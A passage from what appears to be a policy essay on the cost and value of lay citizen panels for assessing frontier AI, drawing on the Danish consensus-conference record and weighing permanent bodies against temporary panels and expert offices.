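A programme limited to AI could be smaller. A generous upper estimate for one panel, based on the 2005 brain research project, is 1.5 million kroner, or about 2.1 million today. The other figures in the table are rough assumptions.

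| Item | Million kroner a year |
|---|---|
| Two consensus conferences | 4.2 |
| Five staff, with office costs | 4.0 |
| Tests of the panels and outside reviews | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.7 |

This comes to about 1.2 million euros a year, excluding model testing, which is far more expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, or at least $200 million a year. The entire old Danish grant, about $2 million in today's money, is 1 per cent of that $200 million.

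Cost is therefore a poor argument against lay panels, but so small a budget also limits what they can do. A body with this budget could afford to ask good questions about frontier AI, though it would have to get most of its facts from organisations with a hundred times as much money.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

The Danish record can also support the opposite conclusion, that a permanent body for lay assessment is unnecessary. Most of the results the Board claimed came from work with experts and politicians, and the Folketing mainly asked it for hearings. Someone who wanted to improve AI policy might reasonably spend all the money on expert staff who could organise hearings at a month's notice.

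Citizen panels also continued in Denmark after the core grant ended. The European panel of 2026 shows how a government can convene citizens for a few months, receive their advice and then disband the panel. A temporary panel has a client from the start, because it is set up only if someone wants it. It also doesn't need political allies to protect its funding in the next budget negotiation.

Youngs (2025), in *Rethinking EU Digital Policies*, reports that some practitioners see once-enthusiastic public authorities pulling back from funding deliberation, partly because the results disappointed them. Youngs wants citizens to have much more influence over AI, but he doubts that organised panels are enough. He thinks many such projects are cut off from the rest of politics, and that democracy also needs open conflict and people who challenge those in power. If he is right, a grant to a citizens'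 group that campaigns on AI might achieve more than a grant to a neutral board.

There is a strong case for using experts to assess what a model can do. A lay panel would be a waste of money for that task, and the shortage of qualified people with access to models is the more urgent problem. The Danish evidence does not justify moving funds from model testing to consensus conferences.

The case for temporary panels is less complete, because a government calls one when it wants advice, and it may not want it on a subject that embarrasses it or that it has not yet noticed. A waste company or a charity would probably not have commissioned the 1987 conference on gene technology. For frontier AI, the embarrassing subjects could include the government's own use of the models and its dependence on the companies that sell them.

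A cheaper arrangement would give an existing expert office a small protected budget for lay panels and let the office choose at least some of their topics. The Norwegian and Dutch offices already combine expert work with lay panels. The office's specialists could explain the evidence to the panels, and the office would not have to justify a separate institution every year. But its leaders might give the panels low priority, or regard themselves as the proper source of advice, as the French parliamentary office did in 1998.
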